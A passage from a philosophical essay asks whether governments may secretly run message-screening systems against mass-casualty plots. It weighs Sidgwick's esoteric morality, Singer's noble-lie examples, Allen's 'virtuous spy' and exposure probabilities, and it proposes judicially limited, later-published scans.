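Even for people who think concealed monitoring can be justified, the justification depends on nobody ever finding out, which the operators can't know when they start. Someone who drives home drunk and hits nobody has still done wrong by taking the risk. The operators take a similar risk with everyone in the country, and if a newspaper exposes the system after 15 years, it will be too late to decide against starting it.

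So Benn has the stronger argument about the gardener, but he doesn't show that the wrong is serious. A person who had to choose between secretly reading one harmless message and letting a thousand people die should read the message. Both those who think concealment is never justifiable and those who think it sometimes is need an argument about whole systems of monitoring.

### Sidgwick's secret doctrine

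Utilitarians think the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone, so they have a reason to allow concealment when an act has good consequences only if nobody hears about it. Henry Sidgwick accepted this in *The Methods of Ethics*, in a passage included in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*. He held that it may be right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly, and to teach some people what it would be wrong to teach others. He admitted that this was paradoxical and that ordinary people would reject it. But he thought utilitarians had good reasons not to try to change their minds, and so concluded that this view should itself stay fairly secret.

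The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his reasoning with two of his examples. It would be a disaster if everyone lied or if everyone stayed celibate. A society can safely announce that celibacy is permissible, since most people will still want to marry. But if it announced that lying was sometimes permissible, people would gradually lose their dislike of lying, and lies would spread. Useful exceptions to the rule against lying therefore have to be kept quiet so that they stay rare.

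A minister could reason about monitoring in the same way. One secret system run by careful people might save many lives, but if the government admitted that secret systems were sometimes right, every police force and tax office would want one. However, nobody outside a secret system can check whether such systems have stayed rare. If five agencies each ran one and each believed it was the only one, Sidgwick's condition would fail without anybody noticing.

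### The surgeon and the ten per cent

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). One of their examples, which the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in *Singer and the Noble Lie*, is a familiar objection to consequentialism. A surgeon is about to operate on the brain of a patient whose heart, liver and kidneys could save four other people. Nobody would suspect anything if the patient died during the operation. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that killing the patient would be right in these circumstances. They think the killing seems monstrous partly because it is one of the rare acts that are right only if the agent can expect perfect secrecy, and they add that nobody should recommend it to others.

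Singer gives a milder example in an interview that Caplan reprints in *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*. He says that asking people to give 10% of their income to charity may do more good than asking for everything they can spare, because a very demanding standard puts people off. If so, he considers the 10% standard an example of esoteric morality. But if someone asked why they shouldn't give 20% or 40%, he would tell them that giving more would be better. Anyone can therefore end this secrecy by asking, whereas with denied monitoring, the minister lies to the journalist who asks.

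The surgeon's case is closer to the screening system, but still not very close. She acts once, alone, in a room where nobody will look for evidence, whereas a national screening system has to run for years and needs engineers, analysts, judges or ministers, and cooperation from banks and phone companies. Sidgwick allowed the most secretive acts only where the agent could reasonably expect *perfect* secrecy. Someone could accept everything he says about the surgeon and still deny that any government could meet this condition.

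His defenders don't think such exceptions are common either. Brad Hooker's reply to them, *Publicity in morality*, notes that they accept that there are strong consequentialist reasons to be transparent and to avoid esoteric morality in most circumstances.

### Government House and its critics

The philosopher Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. In his interview, Singer describes colonial officials who teach the local people simple rules and tell them always to obey, but privately break the rules whenever they judge that this will do more good. Singer agrees that the colonial attitude is objectionable. But he says it isn't essential to esoteric morality, since somebody may be right to break a rule secretly without thinking they belong to a superior class.

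This is a fair reply about the surgeon, who may think herself no wiser than her colleagues. It is less convincing about a government that hides a permanent system from everyone outside one office. Even if such a government doesn't think its citizens stupid, it must decide that they will never have a say in this, and that they will keep following a rule about private letters that the office ignores.

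According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Luban thinks Sidgwick went beyond Government House utilitarianism to "conspiratorial utilitarianism", because the enlightened few hide even the fact that they are hiding something. A utilitarian could reply that some conspiracies are good, but this one is worrying because if the few are wrong about the consequences, the people who could point out the mistake don't know there is anything to discuss.

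Kogelmann looks for a stronger argument in *Government House Moral Theory* (2021), another chapter of *Secret Government*. He considers a version of publicity that forbids officials to hide the reasons and moral theories behind their policies. Under this version, a utilitarian official couldn't defend a policy in the language of rights. Kogelmann tries to support the ban with arguments from Williams's work but concludes that none succeeds.

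That result supports the minister less than it seems to. An official who supports a published screening act for utilitarian reasons, but talks about the right to life in speeches, hides only a rationale. The public can still read the act and judge it on any grounds it likes. It cannot do this with software that a minister hides. Kogelmann may therefore be right that officials can keep their philosophical reasons private, but it does not follow that they can also conceal how they enforce the rules.

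Another difficulty with Sidgwick's doctrine is that it has been in print since 1874, so people can suspect its defenders of acting on it. Caplan read the defence of it by Singer and de Lazari-Radek and concluded that Singer's recent moderation about charity was almost certainly a pose for the greater good. Singer's position doesn't fit that reading neatly, since he says he hasn't endorsed the 10% figure for years and asks more of rich people. But anybody who defends useful lies in public should expect this sort of suspicion. If citizens know that their minister would deny the screening system whether or not it existed, they learn nothing from the denial, and even an honest minister who has no such system can't reassure them.

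### The best case for concealment

Defenders of concealment don't need to be utilitarians. They can treat secret monitoring as a wrong and claim that a great enough danger outweighs it:

1. Unless the government screens everyone's messages, somebody will probably kill thousands of people.
2. If people knew that the screening existed, the killers would avoid it.
3. No less secretive method would prevent the killings nearly as well.
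4. The operators use what they read for nothing else.
5. When all this is true, saving thousands of lives matters more than the wrong of concealing the screening.

So the government may conceal the screening.

The last premise, which is moral, is hard to reject outright. Suppose a defector tells the police that one of the 300,000 users of a messaging service will release a lethal virus within six weeks, and that the plotters will scatter if they learn of any monitoring. The police secretly scan the service, find the plotters, delete everything else and, in the seventh week, publish what they did. It would be strange to insist that they should have announced the scan and let people die. Even Lazar allows that a good enough end can sometimes justify authoritarian means.

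The example works because a specific warning supports each factual premise. Those premises are all weaker in the screening system, which has no end date and no particular suspect.

Killers would to some extent avoid a system they knew about, but how much depends on what they knew. The trigger phrases would help them far more than knowing only that software reads messages, which a careful plotter probably assumes already. Careless plotters may discuss their plans anyway. A man in Florida told ChatGPT how he would kill his former girlfriend months after OpenAI had announced that it might report threats to the police. One angry man proves little about a patient group of poisoners, but the government would need to show that hiding the system's existence catches people whom hiding only the phrases would miss.

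The premise about other methods requires a comparison that the operators may never make. If makers of dangerous pathogens checked their customers, or refused to sell to private buyers, the government might prevent many of the same deaths without reading anyone's messages. Even if total monitoring were the only way to prevent every crime, it might not be justified. Macnish suspects that the guarantee of a society without crime wouldn't justify watching every aspect of people's lives.

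The promise to use the messages for nothing else becomes more tempting to break each year the system runs. An analyst looking for bombs will also come across evidence of child abuse and tax fraud, and details of the opposition leader's private life. Ignoring the child abuse would take unusual discipline, and few people would want the analyst to ignore it, but each sensible exception makes the next one easier.

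### Who checks the premises

Even if the factual premises are true of some system, the people who judge them true will be those who want to run it. They can't show their evidence to anyone who might disagree without giving the secret away. Officials who have wrongly convinced themselves that there is an emergency will also feel just as sure as officials who face a real one.

A policy that lets officials conceal monitoring whenever they sincerely believe the premises must therefore be judged by every case in which they would believe them. If they were right one time in ten, the policy would produce nine unjustified secret systems for each justified one. It could still do more good than harm if the justified system saved a city and the other nine did little damage. But nobody outside those nine could find out how much damage they did, so nobody could tell whether the policy did more good than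 harm.

President George W. Bush's secret surveillance programme shows how the premise about other methods can fail. After the attacks of September 2001, Bush authorised the NSA to listen to conversations between Americans and people overseas without asking the special court that Congress had created for such requests. Allen (2008) recounts in *The Virtuous Spy* that Bush and his lawyers appealed to his powers as commander-in-chief and to the war on terror. But the court already sat in total secrecy and had a fast procedure for urgent cases, so Bush did not need to bypass it to keep the surveillance hidden from terrorists. In January 2007, just over a year after the *New York Times* revealed the programme, he agreed to use the court.

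Concealment also makes operators less likely to discover and correct their mistakes. If the software wrongly flags 500 people a year, it will have flagged 10,000 after 20 years. Some of them would complain if a published act authorized the monitoring, and the engineers would learn from the complaints which jokes and hobbies confuse the software. Under a secret order, the engineers hear only from analysts, who may never learn why an innocent person wrote an odd message.

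### The chance of exposure

Concealment spares people the feeling of control only while it lasts. If the chance that a secret comes out in any given year is *q*, the chance that it comes out within *n* years is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If a concealed system has a 5% chance of being exposed each year, its chance of being exposed within 20 years is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The 5% is an assumption, but not a pessimistic one. If 500 people know about the system and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of revealing it, whether from conscience, through carelessness or after a quarrel with the boss, the yearly chance of exposure is 4.9%. With 2,000 people, it would be 18%.

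In the original example, 50,000 people felt watched after parliament published its act. If they felt that way for all 20 years, publication would produce a million person-years of felt control. Concealment produces none until it is exposed, after which a larger number of people feel watched each year. The table shows how much larger that number must be for concealment to be worse than publication, assuming that any exposure comes at the start of a year.

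| Yearly chance of exposure | Chance within 20 years | Average number of years exposed, out of 20 | Concealment is worse if exposure upsets more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 2.0 | 507,000 people |
| 5% | 64% | 7.8 | 128,000 people |
| 10% | 88% | 12.1 | 83,000 people |

At 5%, concealment causes more felt control than publication if exposure makes more than about one person in 390 feel watched. A scandal could easily do that. In the original example, only one person in a hundred would read about a dull act of parliament, but months of headlines might reach half the country. If one in a hundred of those 25 million people felt watched, that would be 250,000 people. They would also be reacting to the deception and would have reason to wonder what else the government was hiding.

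The feeling of being watched might fade, as it seems to have done for many people after the Snowden leaks, but concealment could still be worse than publication. If the feeling lasted only two years after either publication or exposure, publication would certainly upset 50,000 people for that time, while exposure would have a 64% chance of happening and would upset a larger number. Concealment would then be worse on average if exposure upset more than 78,000 people. Only a government that could keep its secret for much longer than most, or whose citizens didn't much mind being deceived, should expect concealment to reduce felt control.

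Exposure affects safety too. Suppose that someone plots a massacre every two years on average, that a hidden system would stop 90% of the plots, and that a published one would stop 60%. Over 20 years, the published system would stop six of the ten plots. The hidden system would stay hidden for 12.2 of those years on average and then perform like the published one, so it would stop about 7.8, nearly two more. But if the scandal led parliament to abolish the system, it would stop only about 5.5, fewer than the published one. So even an official who cares only about saving lives has to consider how angry people will be when they find out.

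Defenders of secrecy might say that these sums ignore the secrets that never came out. Joe Walker raised this point when he interviewed Singer. He could think only of noble lies that had backfired, such as American officials playing down masks early in the Covid pandemic, possibly to save them for medical staff. He wondered whether this was because the successful ones stay hidden. Singer thought there must be successful examples but couldn't name one on the spot, and offered the invasion of Iraq as another failure. Walker is right that known failures don't show how often secrets fail. But for the same reason, nobody can point to a record of success, so the operators would be relying on a success rate that they can't estimate from history.

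### Allen's virtuous spy

Allen's approach is less abstract than Doyle's or Sidgwick's. She starts from an "anti-spying principle" that spying on other adults is wrong without a good enough reason. She thinks a spy resembles a cheat because spying exploits other people's confidence in rules that the spy secretly breaks. But she allows spying to protect children, oneself or others, for example to avert a school massacre. The parents of the two boys who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 didn't know their sons were storing weapons at home, and she thinks parents may search a teenager's room for signs of that kind of danger.

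But a good reason doesn't justify every method. Allen thinks a virtuous spy first makes sure no less harmful way of getting the information would work, then collects no more than necessary and respects the target's other interests. Even a wrongdoer is entitled to some privacy, for instance when talking to a lawyer or therapist.

Allen's examples mostly involve people who had a respectable aim but went too far. Jeanine Pirro, who ran for attorney general of New York in 2006, suspected that her husband was having an affair that could ruin her campaign. Allen thinks she was justified in spying on him, but not in considering hiding a microphone on his yacht, which would have recorded the private conversations of everyone aboard. The computer company Hewlett-Packard wanted to know who was leaking its board's secrets. Its investigators obtained telephone records by impersonating people, including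 journalists, even though frank conversations or changes of staff might have stopped the leaks.

The screening system has a better aim than either, preventing massacres, but its method is much closer to that of the microphone on the yacht. It collects everyone's messages, including those to and from lawyers and therapists, to learn whether one person is planning a murder. Deleting unmatched messages at once would help, as would a rule that analysts stop reading once they see a conversation is irrelevant, which American law already requires of police who tap phones. But these measures only limit what happens after the system has collected everything. Allen compares a good spy to a surgeon who cuts sparingly, and by that standard a warning about a particular group justifies much more than a general fear that someone might be dangerous.

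Her standard also leaves open who decides whether it has been met. The secret court that Bush avoided granted all 2,072 requests it received in 2005. Officials may have submitted only good requests because they knew what the judges would accept. Or the judges, who heard only from the government, may have found it hard to refuse.

### A suspect, a programme and a denial

The case for concealment is strongest when the police secretly watch a particular suspect, because they have evidence against that person, telling the suspect would defeat the purpose, and the need for secrecy ends with the investigation. Benn's objection still applies, since the suspect is choosing under a false impression. But a person who is planning a massacre has no claim to plan it in private, and an innocent suspect can at least find out afterwards and complain. With independent approval, a time limit and later notice,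 this kind of secrecy can be right even in ordinary policing. Without these safeguards, it depends too much on the officer's good character, as the hidden cameras in the Spanish supermarket depended on the manager's.

An undisclosed programme needs a far stronger justification, because it deceives everybody and nobody can object to it. The six-week scan for the virus shows that such a justification is possible. The scan followed a specific warning, lasted only a short time and came with a promise to publish, and its very existence had to be kept from the plotters. Screening for a permanent danger, such as home-made pathogens, can't be so brief. After 20 years, news of the screening system would probably have leaked, and its builders would have spent that time as the only judges of whether it was still necessary.

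Parliament could prepare for emergencies by passing a public law that allowed one undisclosed scan at a time, for no more than 90 days, if a panel of judges agreed that disclosure would defeat the scan's purpose. The panel would have to report the scan to parliament within a week and publish an account within a year, whatever the scan had found. Under this form of second-order publicity, people would know that a scan could be running but not whether one was, which might make some of them constantly uneasy. But they could repeal the law, and they would eventually learn how the government had used it.

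The deadline for publishing an account within a year gives the government a reason to read as little as possible, because it must expect to defend the scan to people who know what it did. A republican would still say that the officials dominate people during the 90 days if only their own consciences restrain them, so the judges and parliament must be able to stop the scan, not just hear about it.

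Public denial is the hardest form of concealment to justify. If an undisclosed programme is permissible for 90 days, a minister can usually protect it by refusing to comment, provided the government gives the same non-answer every time. Police do this when asked about their investigations. A lie then adds little protection, and it does more harm because it persuades people who had begun to look that there is nothing to find.

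Lying about monitoring may be justified in exceptional cases. An hour before the police arrest the people with the virus, a reporter might call to ask whether a scan is under way. If "no comment" would immediately be reported on the news, an officer could be right to lie and then correct the lie that evening. The officer would be deceiving one person for a few hours about an operation that will soon be public. By contrast, a minister who tells parliament that the government doesn't read people's messages, and intends them to believe it for as long as the system runs, is deceiving the people whose permission the system needs.
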